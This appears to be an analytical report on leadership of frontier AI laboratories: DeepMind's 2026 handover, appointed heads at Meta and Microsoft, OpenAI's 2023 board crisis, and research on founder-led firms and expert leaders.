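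Hassabis may also have stopped running Gemini well before August. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier, and two said that Hassabis had reduced his role soon after launching Gemini in 2023. On the day the news broke, Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that it meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory. Hassabis told staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". One engineer complained to Nolan of never seeing Hassabis in the Gemini area of the office, though a Google spokesperson said he was present and worked both London and California hours.

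Google DeepMind formally went from founder-led to professionally managed on 5 August 2026, but for the staff rivals most wanted to hire, the change seems to have happened by mid-2025. A comparison of retention before and after the handover would give different results depending on which date is used.

### Google and Discovery Loop since August

At a meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would stay the same. Google didn't immediately explain what would happen to the departing leaders' teams, some of which had been unusually free to do research unrelated to Gemini.

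Google's models recovered. In August, Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. In late October, his company announced that a version of Gemini 4 was "the new #1". Google had started training Gemini 4 before the change of leadership, so Kavukcuoglu's promotion can't fully explain the recovery, although his earlier work on Gemini may have contributed. Any lasting damage from the departures may appear only in later models.

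Discovery Loop has grown quickly. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that it had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people. It builds AI agents that propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, and Dean reported more than 5,000 of these automated rounds of improvement. He also wrote that productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere. He didn't say how he measured this, and as a founder who was recruiting, he had an incentive to overstate it.

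Alphabet joined the funding round, and Google promised computing power for at least the first year. Google has therefore kept a financial interest in Dean's work and a research partnership with his company, which it could not do with Shazeer or Jumper, but it lost the right to decide what he works on. Dean didn't say how many of the 43 came from Google, which would help show whether the four founders' exit led others to leave.

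Most of the best-known people who left DeepMind in 2026 went to founder-led organisations. This is weak evidence in favour of founders, because founders run six of the nine laboratories compared earlier, and anyone who left to start a company counts as having gone to a founder-led one. Meta's laboratory, which has an appointed head, attracted about a fifth of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the year to August, according to figures that Nolan reports.

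### Appointed outsiders at Meta and Microsoft

Zuckerberg recruited Wang through a deal in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta and at the end of that month took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed Meta's existing AI teams. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead AI products. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist. Critics have questioned Wang's research experience, but he had Zhao, a prominent researcher, working with him almost from the start.

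The people already at Meta had a harder time. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation but spared the small team that Wang had assembled to build its most advanced models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had founded the company's research laboratory in 2013, now reported to Wang. He left at the end of the year to start his own company. By August 2026, Hill-Smith ranked a Meta model ahead of Google's best. So bringing in an outsider didn't stop Meta from catching up, though Meta also spent extraordinary sums on new researchers and chips, and Zuckerberg might have got the same result with an insider.

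In a similar deal in March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, so he too had been a founder before he became an appointed executive.

At first Suleyman ran consumer products such as Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, while OpenAI supplied the company's most capable models. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted its own pursuit of artificial general intelligence until the two companies revised the terms in October 2025. The next month Suleyman announced a team to build frontier models. In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave Copilot to another executive, Jacob Andreou, and left Suleyman to concentrate on models. Suleyman kept the same employer and boss, but decisions made above him changed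 his job. A researcher who joins a corporate laboratory for a particular project also risks having executives change the job.

### Managers who work for a founder

Founder-led laboratories also hire professional managers, mostly to run things other than research. Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery-delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI in August 2025 as chief executive of applications. She became responsible for products and the related business, while Altman kept research, computing power and safety. In April 2026 she went on medical leave, and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over her product work.

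Barret Zoph held senior jobs under two founders within a few months. He was a vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, who fired him as chief technology officer in January 2026. He and the company disagree about why. OpenAI then rehired him to run enterprise sales, and he had left again by late June, as Kahn reports.

Anthropic hired Rahul Patil from the payments company Stripe as its chief technology officer in October 2025. He replaced Sam McCandlish, one of the seven founders who share the Class F votes, and McCandlish became chief architect. A founder can hand over a large part of the management this way and still keep the votes and much of the technical direction. At DeepMind, by contrast, an appointed executive now makes the decisions, with the founder as an adviser.

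### Research on founders and their successors

Scholars have compared founders with professional managers in many other industries. Their results look contradictory at first, partly because they studied very different companies.

In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), a study of 202 internet companies, the management scholar Noam Wasserman estimated that finishing the first product and each new round of funding raised the chance that a founder would be replaced as chief executive. The company needed different skills once it had something to sell, and investors gained the power to insist on them. A founder who did well could therefore lose the job sooner. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), which covered 212 American start-ups, he reported that half the founders were no longer chief executive after three years and that fewer than a quarter led their company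 when it went public.

Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) compared the valuations of 6,130 American start-ups by whether the founder was still chief executive and whether the founder controlled the board. Each form of control was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation, measured as what investors judged the company to be worth before adding their money. If the reductions compound, a start-up that would be valued at $100 million with neither form of founder control would be valued at about $61 million to $69 million with both.

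Wasserman argues that founders who want to keep control turn down money and experienced people, and so build a smaller company. The causation may also run the other way. Investors may pay more for a company they can control, and a founder whose company attracts little interest may keep control because nobody offers enough to get it.

Michael Ewens and Matt Marx tried to address this difficulty in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018). In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't. But boards tend to replace founders when a company is already in trouble, so one would expect that pattern even if replacement helped. Ewens and Marx needed something that made replacement easier or harder for reasons unrelated to a start-up's performance.

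Ewens and Marx compared start-ups that had a larger or smaller supply of potential replacements for their founders because of changes in state law. Non-compete agreements stop employees from joining a rival for a certain time, and 14 American states changed how they treated these agreements between 1995 and 2016. Stricter enforcement leaves fewer outside executives free to take over a start-up. In this comparison, replacing founders appeared to improve performance, the opposite of the earlier result. The estimate applies only to companies where the supply of executives determined whether the founder was replaced. It also assumes that the changes in law had little other effect on start-ups, which is debatable because non-compete agreements can also stop a start-up from hiring engineers.

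Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reached a much more favourable view of founders in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009). He studied the largest public companies in the United States, 11% of which had a founder as chief executive. An investor who put equal amounts into each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. After adjusting for differences in industry, company and chief executive, Fahlenbrach found an advantage of 4.4% a year, which compounds to roughly 54% over a decade. Founder-led companies also spent more on research and development.

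Share returns are an imperfect measure of management, because if investors already know that a founder is excellent, the share price will reflect it and later returns will be ordinary. Fahlenbrach's result therefore suggests that founder-led companies did better than investors expected, which isn't quite the same as being better run.

*Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (2017), by Victor Bennett, Megan Lawrence and Raffaella Sadun, compares management practices at founder-run companies with those at other companies. It uses the World Management Survey, in which trained interviewers ask managers at mid-sized manufacturers how they monitor production, set targets, and reward or promote staff, then score 18 practices from 1 to 5. Companies run by their founders had the lowest average score of any type of ownership and leadership. Low scores went with weaker performance in founder-run companies,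 as they did elsewhere, so founders don't seem to have simply found a looser style that suited them.

| Study | Companies | Measure | Result for founders | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserman (2017) | 6,130 American start-ups | Valuation by investors | 17.1% to 22.0% lower for each kind of control | Founders of less sought-after companies may keep control more easily |
| Ewens and Marx (2018) | Start-ups backed by venture capital | Later performance | Replacement helps, once the method allows for boards replacing founders of struggling companies | Changes in the law may have affected start-ups in other ways |
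| Fahlenbrach (2009) | Largest American public companies | Share returns, 1993 to 2002 | 4.4% to 8.3% a year higher | Weaker founders had mostly lost the job already |
| Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun (2017) | Mid-sized manufacturers in many countries | Scores for 18 management practices | Lowest average score | Formal practices may matter less in research |

These findings can all be true. Wasserman's figures show that most founders don't stay in charge until their company goes public. Those who still run it when it becomes one of the largest in the country have survived years of pressure from investors and competitors. Fahlenbrach compared these exceptional founders with ordinary successors, whereas Ewens and Marx studied younger companies, where many unsuitable founders were still in charge. A founder can also be careless about targets and appraisals and still make a fortune for shareholders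 by backing the right research.

### How far the findings apply to AI laboratories

These studies provide evidence on whether founders run companies well, but none measured whether senior employees stayed. A well-run laboratory presumably keeps more of its researchers, but this is an assumption.

The appointed heads of AI laboratories also differ from the professional managers in most of this research. Ewens and Marx studied how easily start-ups could find experienced executives to replace a founder. Very few people have run a frontier laboratory, and Meta and Microsoft each found a head by making a large deal with a start-up whose founder joined them as part of it. Google promoted Kavukcuoglu, a researcher who had been at DeepMind nearly from the start. He is the only one of the three who took over from a founder, Hassabis, who stayed on as chair. A study of hired managers replacing start-up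 founders is therefore weak evidence about these cases.

The researchers also compared whole companies, not divisions. Meta would count as founder-led in a sample like Fahlenbrach's, though an appointee runs its laboratory. Wang can spend so heavily on research because Meta's founder, who holds a majority of the votes, allows it, so any benefit of founder control may extend to a laboratory run by an appointed executive.

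Wasserman's trade-off between control and money seems weakest for the most successful laboratories, because it depends on investors being able to demand power in return for their capital. Anthropic's founders acquired extra votes as the company prepared for its record share sale. When investors are that eager, founders can have both control and money. A laboratory that is falling behind and needs cash is much more like the companies Wasserman studied, and its founders may have to choose between the two.

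The work on management practices may apply more directly, at least as a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so fast that many of their managers must be new to the job, and even a brilliant founder can't replace managers who settle disputes over computing power or notice that a team is exhausted. But some practices designed for factories won't suit research, where it is hard to set a good target a year in advance. DeepMind had the resources of one of the world's most experienced employers, and its researchers still complained about bureaucracy and burnout.

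## How a threat of mass resignation overturned a board: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's employees had no legal say over who ran the company in November 2023, but their threat to resign helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman within days. Investors and Microsoft helped them, which makes it harder to judge how much power the employees had on their own.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

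OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. The non-profit's directors governed both, and nobody outside the board could vote them out, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman (the board's chairman and OpenAI's president), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three outsiders with no shares in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Three other directors had left earlier in the year and had not been replaced, so four votes made a majority. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director in writing, without a meeting or warning.

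Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman on 16 November. They announced the decision the next day, a Friday. In OpenAI's statement (2023), they said that Altman's lack of candour had made the board's job harder, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

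On Saturday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had his lawyers draw up papers for a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him, according to documents shown in court and reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). OpenAI's directors, seeking their own way to resolve the crisis, discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, according to Lopatto, who covered Toner's testimony for The Verge. Those talks soon ended.

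Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the directors turned him down. They replaced Murati, who was trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted one.

The employees' letter circulated on Monday, and by the end of the day 747 of the 770 staff (97%) had signed it, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the *Financial Times* (reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy but couldn't confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI. In the text MoneyCentral reproduced, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board stepped down, appointed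 two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The three outside directors could still outvote Sutskever three to one. On Monday night they were prepared to test whether the staff would really resign, but late on Tuesday they settled. Altman returned as chief executive. According to messages Altman and Taylor sent to employees, D'Angelo kept his seat and was joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman didn't get their seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

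The employees got their chief executive back but not a completely new board. Microsoft also influenced the result. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others.

### Why the directors acted

For more than two years, most of what outsiders knew about the directors' reasons came from interviews and unnamed sources. Several of the people involved then testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused it of betraying its charitable mission.

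Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had spent at least a year considering Altman's removal, and that at the board's request he had written a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati complained in recorded testimony that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In September 2022, she had written to him that constant panic and changing priorities were causing "chaos and churn".

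The sworn accounts are mainly about Altman's conduct as a manager and his dealings with the board. The directors also had concerns about safety procedures, but Murati described her own complaints as "completely management related". In 2023 the press had suggested more dramatic causes for his firing, including a secret research breakthrough called Q\*.

These witnesses are less independent of one another than they appear. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's 52-page document. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had believed what she told him and hadn't checked it with the other people he named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". According to Lopatto, Toner acknowledged that the directors, for their part, had neither heard Altman's and Brockman's side nor looked at their personnel files.

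Nobody has ruled publicly on whether the accusations were true. The law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI never released a full report. The jury in Musk's case found for OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so it didn't have to decide whether Altman had been honest.

### How the threat worked

A board that holds every vote can still be overturned if most of the staff can leave together, another employer is ready to hire them, and each employee expects the others to go. Microsoft's offer mattered so much because of its effect on each employee's decision about whether to leave.

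Suppose an engineer values her job at an intact OpenAI at 100, and at only 20 if all her colleagues have gone. If a share *p* of them leaves, staying is worth 100 − 80*p*. She could find a job elsewhere by herself that is worth 40. (The numbers are invented.) Without Microsoft, she gains by leaving only if

100 − 80*p* < 40, so *p* > 0.75.

An employee would have to believe that more than three-quarters of her colleagues were about to quit, while they were all waiting to be sure that she would quit too.

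Microsoft's offer let them go to the same place. Suppose a job there is worth 40 if she arrives alone and 80 if everybody comes, or 40 + 40*p*. She now gains by leaving if

100 − 80*p* < 40 + 40*p*, so *p* > 0.5.

The offer matters even more to a recruiter or junior engineer whose other prospects are worth only 20. Without it, that person would never do better by leaving, no matter how many colleagues left.

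Even with the offer, everyone might have stayed. If an employee expects nobody to leave, staying is worth 100 to her and moving is worth 40. If she expects everybody to leave, staying is worth 20 and moving is worth 80. Her choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do, and OpenAI's staff gave each other evidence of that. Over the weekend, hundreds posted hearts in support of Altman and repeated the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". On Monday they could see hundreds of names on the letter.

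Signing was also much easier than leaving. In this example, employees are better off at an intact OpenAI than at Microsoft, even if everyone moves, so an employee could sign in the hope of never having to go. Some of the 97% who signed might therefore not have resigned, and the settlement came before anyone could find out how many would.

Leading researchers needed Microsoft less than their colleagues did. An OpenAI investor told the *Financial Times* that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match researchers' salaries. But those offers would have scattered the team. In testimony quoted by Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella said he wanted "to hang on to the band". He said he didn't want recruiters to pick off the employees or Altman to start a separate company.

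The offer also changed what the directors stood to lose. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and affected the board's view of how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI might have collapsed, but no single rival would have taken on its whole team. With everyone at Microsoft, much the same team could have carried on under Altman, outside the non-profit's authority.

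Her account is hard to reconcile with Murati's message to Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But Murati wrote it between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and the directors had until Tuesday night to change their minds. By then they had lost Sutskever's support and the prospect of a merger with Anthropic.

### Why almost everyone signed

Many employees plainly admired Altman, but the letter isn't a reliable measure of how many, because someone who thought him a poor manager could still have signed it to save the company. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though they had given the board much of its case against him. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, warned at the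 time that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. The sale's influence on employees is hard to judge. Sutskever held about $4 billion of vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he said under oath that he hadn't worried about losing his stake, but employees with far less money might have felt differently.

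Social pressure also played a part. Staff pressed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. An unnamed employee told Business Insider a few weeks later that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft and that some colleagues had felt pressured to sign. These are press accounts, not testimony, but they are consistent with the number of signatures. Once 700 people have signed a letter, anyone who hasn't stands out, so the last few dozen signatures are weaker evidence of what the signers thought than the first few.

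The directors' behaviour probably persuaded many employees who cared little about Altman or the share sale to sign the letter. The directors had dismissed a successful chief executive without giving an example of what he had done wrong, then replaced his successor two days later. The signatories also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever recalled under oath that Toner had said something similar. Even Shear, whom the directors had just chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a profile of the people involved.

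The directors might have kept more support if Murati had backed them openly. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had influenced the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, without realising "that she was the wind". The directors may also have had reason to be cautious about speaking up. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

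Nobody surveyed the signatories about their motives, and only 23 people did not sign, too few for a useful comparison. Fear that the company would collapse and distrust of the board seem the best explanation, because they account for the signatures of Murati and Sutskever as well as those of Altman's admirers. The share sale would also have given most employees a reason to sign.

Both insiders who had complained about Altman later left. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. He said in his deposition that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati left late that year and founded Thinking Machines Lab. In Hirschman's terms, they had tried voice and then chose exit, although Sutskever did not mention the failure of his complaints when he explained his departure. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo are still at OpenAI.

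### Whether staff could restrain a chief executive

Employees used this power to restore a chief executive, and using it against one would be harder. In 2023 they only had to agree that the board should reverse its decision. People who object to a chief executive must agree on what is wrong, what should change and perhaps who should take over. Altman could also help coordinate his supporters, and he texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. A chief executive facing a revolt would oppose the organisers and control their pay, promotion and jobs, and large investors might well side with management.

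Staff have sometimes changed a company's policy without trying to change its leader, though they may have to organise again for each new project. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google didn't renew the contract. But it was supplying the Pentagon with AI again by 2026, when Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind in protest.

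Permanent institutions might help. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist proposes that AI researchers press for an elected representative on the board, or for works councils, staff bodies that management must consult about certain decisions. *Researchers United* argues that laboratories need to keep these researchers, who may notice dangers before executives do and may be more willing to sacrifice money for their values. The 2023 share sale is a reason to doubt the last claim, since employees who own shares can lose money when a laboratory slows down.

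A director elected by staff might have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI by warning the board how employees would react and by giving employees someone they trusted to hear the evidence. Sutskever was both an employee and a board member, yet he said in his deposition that he hadn't expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". A director who needed their votes would have had more reason to find out. But one representative can be outvoted, and usually couldn't tell colleagues about confidential discussions.

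Evidence from Germany offers some reassurance to executives who fear that employee directors would slow a company down. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies incorporated before and after August 1994, when Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations to give workers' representatives a third of board seats. It found no effect on wages, and the companies with worker directors invested, if anything, more. The result might disappoint reformers, because it suggests that a minority of seats doesn't change very much. None of these companies had to decide whether a new AI model was safe to release, so the findings may not apply to such decisions.

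American law protects employees who organise, but generally not supervisors, and a senior researcher who directs a team may count as a supervisor. The law also forbids employers from dominating or financing staff bodies that deal with them over pay and working conditions. A works council that management created and funded could therefore be illegal unless it kept to other subjects, such as how the laboratory tests its models. Anthropic's employees have votes through their Class E shares, but only on limited matters.

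OpenAI has also grown from 770 employees to about 4,500, so a newcomer is less likely to know what most colleagues think. And the researchers best placed to lead a campaign are the ones rivals most want to hire. The Brookings commentary acknowledges that some people resigned after finding they couldn't change their laboratory's direction, and that others with similar ideas will replace them. If the most dissatisfied people keep leaving one at a time, a laboratory may never have enough of them at once to threaten a mass resignation.

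## Whether a chief executive needs technical depth

Of the nine laboratory heads listed earlier, only Dario Amodei, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Ilya Sutskever were well known for AI research before taking charge. Sam Altman never worked as a researcher, and OpenAI became the world's best-known AI company under him. So a person can run a successful frontier laboratory without technical depth. Such depth may still help, though probably much more with some decisions than with others.

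### The scientific decisions that reach the top

The head of a laboratory spends a lot of time on things a research career doesn't teach, such as raising money, negotiating for chips and dealing with governments. Scientific questions reach the head when the answer would commit much of the budget or when senior researchers can't agree.

Dividing computing power among research bets is the most expensive of these decisions. Suppose two teams want the next big training run. On a small model, one team's method gets 20% of test questions wrong and the other's gets 22%. But each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the first error rate by 10% and the second by 15%. After three such increases, the first method is at 20 × 0.9³ = 14.6% and the second at 22 × 0.85³ = 13.5%, so the method that looked worse is now better. These figures are invented, but laboratories extend trends like this to choose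 between methods. The arithmetic is easy, but judging whether a trend will hold in a run a thousand times larger takes experience of large runs.

To judge a claimed result, a chief executive needs to know how tests can mislead. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or a team may have tuned its own method carefully and the rival method hardly at all, or reported only the best of twenty attempts. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score on a popular public ranking, but the score came from a version tuned for conversation that was different from the one it released. Meta denied having trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was by then leaving the company, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. A chief executive with research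 experience might have questioned the score before the launch, although Meta published it even with LeCun on its staff.

Choosing research leaders requires knowing the people as well as the science. Some important AI papers have hundreds of authors, and an outsider can't easily tell which of them had the idea. Someone who has worked in the field may know, or at least know whom to ask.

The decision to release or delay a model is only partly technical. Someone has to judge whether a bad test result reflects a real weakness, whether another month of training would fix it, and whether the model could help a user do serious harm. The chief executive must also weigh revenue, the law and what competitors are about to release, and a researcher has no special advantage in judging these. A chief executive without technical depth can still decide to delay a release, but must rely on someone else's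 judgment that the delay will help.

### What a research background could add

For *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), the management researcher Amanda Goodall asked 26 heads of British and American universities why a distinguished scholar might do their job better. Some of their reasons apply readily to AI laboratories, as do some that Goodall and Pogrebna later proposed for motor racing in *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (2014).

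The most obvious benefit of technical depth is better judgement, since an expert can question a proposal directly instead of relying on a summary from somebody who may want it to succeed. Credibility was the benefit university heads cited most often. "You have to know the game; if not you lack credibility," one former president said. A researcher who is denied computing power may accept the decision more easily from someone who clearly understood the proposal. An expert may also recruit better, because experts can recognise talent and because candidates take the chief executive's own research record as a sign that the laboratory values research. Someone who has done research also knows what conditions it requires, including how long a good project can go without producing anything.

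These are plausible reasons, but most university presidents are former academics, so they would be inclined to think that scholarship matters.

### Delegating to a chief scientist

A chief executive can also get technical judgement from a chief scientist, who advises on research or directs it. OpenAI works partly this way. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, ranked about 300 projects every month or two to decide how to divide computing power. Altman could hardly do that himself while raising tens of billions of dollars, even if he had a doctorate. Research knowledge also goes out of date. A former researcher who has spent five years with investors may no longer understand the field, yet be more confident about it than a newcomer would be.

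A chief executive who relies on a chief scientist still has to choose that person, and then decide what to do when other senior researchers think the chief scientist is wrong. Press accounts of OpenAI in 2023 describe friction between Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, and Pachocki, whom the company had promoted to a senior research post. A chief executive who can't judge the science has to settle such a dispute by reputation, past results or loyalty. Chief scientists aren't neutral, because some of the competing projects are usually their own.

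A careful chief executive can partly compensate for a lack of technical depth. Two teams can agree before an experiment what result would settle their disagreement, and a third team can try to reproduce a surprising claim. These precautions work well for checking results, but they are less useful for deciding which idea deserves a large training run, when nobody yet has results at that scale.

Putting an expert in charge creates a different risk, that the expert will favour his or her own approach. LeCun has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence and that laboratories should build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He may be right, but if he had controlled all of Meta's AI budget, the company would probably have had little to rival ChatGPT. Stubborn experts also sometimes succeed, as Sutskever and Amodei did when they pushed for ever larger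 language models at OpenAI while many researchers thought the idea crude.

### Evidence from universities and hospitals

Goodall's interviews accompanied a statistical study of 55 British research universities and 157 of their heads. The government graded the research of university departments in 1992, 1996 and 2001. Goodall counted how often other scholars had cited each head's work and adjusted the count for field, because a leading molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She then compared the adjusted counts for the heads of the early 1990s with the change in their universities' number of top-graded departments by 2001.

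Each extra point on her citation scale was associated with 0.24 more top departments nine years later. The heads of the five universities that gained the most averaged 13.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the five that gained the least. A gap of that size would correspond to about two and a half extra top departments. Leaders' citations also predicted gains from 1992 to 1996, but not from 1996 to 2001.

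Successful universities might simply attract famous heads. Goodall tested this and found that a university's grades in 1992 didn't predict how highly cited its head was in 2001. She also accounted for universities with few top departments having more room to gain them. These checks make reverse causation less likely, but they can't rule out a shared cause. For example, a university that has already decided to spend money to improve its ranking may hire a celebrated scholar as part of the plan, and would have risen under someone else. Her data also covered too few years to show whether a university improved after replacing a less cited head with a more cited one.

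A department chair works much more closely with researchers than a university president does. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) followed 169 chairs of 58 American economics departments. When a chair's citations were one standard deviation higher, the department's later research output rose by half a standard deviation more. The number of papers the chair had written made no difference. Each additional citation brought a smaller gain, and the total benefit peaked at around 9,100 citations, although only ten chairs had more than that. Chairing a department is often an unpopular job, so highly cited researchers may accept it only when the department is already improving, which could explain some of the association.

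The hospital evidence is weaker. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) used a magazine's ranking of the 100 best American hospitals in each of three specialties. Hospitals with a doctor as chief executive scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale. The data came from a single point in time, and Goodall acknowledges that the best hospitals and medically trained executives may seek each other out. Part of each score also came from a survey of doctors' opinions, which probably favours famous teaching hospitals regardless of who runs them.

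*Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOS Have Better Leapfrog Scores?* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2021) found no such advantage in a broader sample of 1,926 American hospitals, 139 of them led by doctors. After adjusting for size and region, it found no link between having a doctor in charge and a widely used safety grade. It also describes an earlier study of patient surveys, in which hospitals run by doctors did better on five of twelve measures, including the overall rating, but no better on how well doctors and nurses communicated. The 2021 comparison isn't conclusive, because it included only hospitals with a published safety grade. Still, Goodall's result seems to depend on looking at elite hospitals and on how one defines a good hospital.

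Expertise may matter as much in other managers as in the chief executive. Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found, in research cited by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that hospitals did better when more of their managers had clinical degrees. By analogy, a laboratory with researchers throughout its management might do well under a chief executive who isn't a researcher. This supports delegation, as long as the chief executive listens to those managers.

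### Racing drivers and inventors

Formula 1 teams share the same goal, and their results are public. Goodall and Pogrebna studied 141 team heads over every season from 1950 to 2011. Cars finished in the top three 17% of the time under former drivers, 16% under former mechanics, 12% under managers from other industries and 8% under engineers with degrees. After adjusting for team, track and year, they found that only the former drivers did clearly better than the managers. Cars were 16 percentage points more likely to finish in the top three under a head with ten years of competitive racing experience than under one with none.

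Controlling for the team addresses the objection that Ferrari can hire whomever it likes, but a team might still hire a former driver in the years when it has a good car and plenty of money.

The result for engineers is harder to explain. Goodall and Pogrebna argue that racing is the core business of a Formula 1 team, so an engineer who never raced is less of an expert. But the core business could equally be building a fast car, in which case the result would count against expert leaders. AI laboratories present the same problem. Their equivalent of a driver might be someone who has led large training runs, written famous papers, or built products that people use, and a recruiter could reach quite different conclusions depending on which definition they chose.

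Technology companies are a closer match to frontier AI laboratories. In *Inventor CEOs*, Islam and Zein (2018) examined 543 large American high-technology firms from 1992 to 2008 and identified 150 chief executives who held at least one patent in their own name. Firms under these inventors filed about 35% more patents the following year than comparable firms, and those patents received more citations. The pattern remained after Islam and Zein accounted for research spending, technical degrees and whether the chief executive had founded the firm.

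Innovative firms may choose inventors to run them, so Islam and Zein looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the firm's performance, such as sudden death or illness. When a non-inventor replaced an inventor, the firm produced fewer and less influential patents and its market value fell, compared with similar firms that replaced one non-inventor with another. This is the best evidence here that a leader's technical experience has an effect of its own. However, there can't have been many such departures among 150 people, and about half of the inventors were still filing patents while in charge, so some firms lost an active inventor as well as a chief executive.

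Islam and Zein also offer a way to test whether experts favour their own approach. Firms filed 22% more patents in the technical fields where their chief executive had experience. Patents in those fields were worth about $549,000 more on average than the same firms' other patents, which suggests the difference was not favouritism, since one would expect pet projects to be worth less. However, nobody can count the good ideas in other fields that the firms never pursued.

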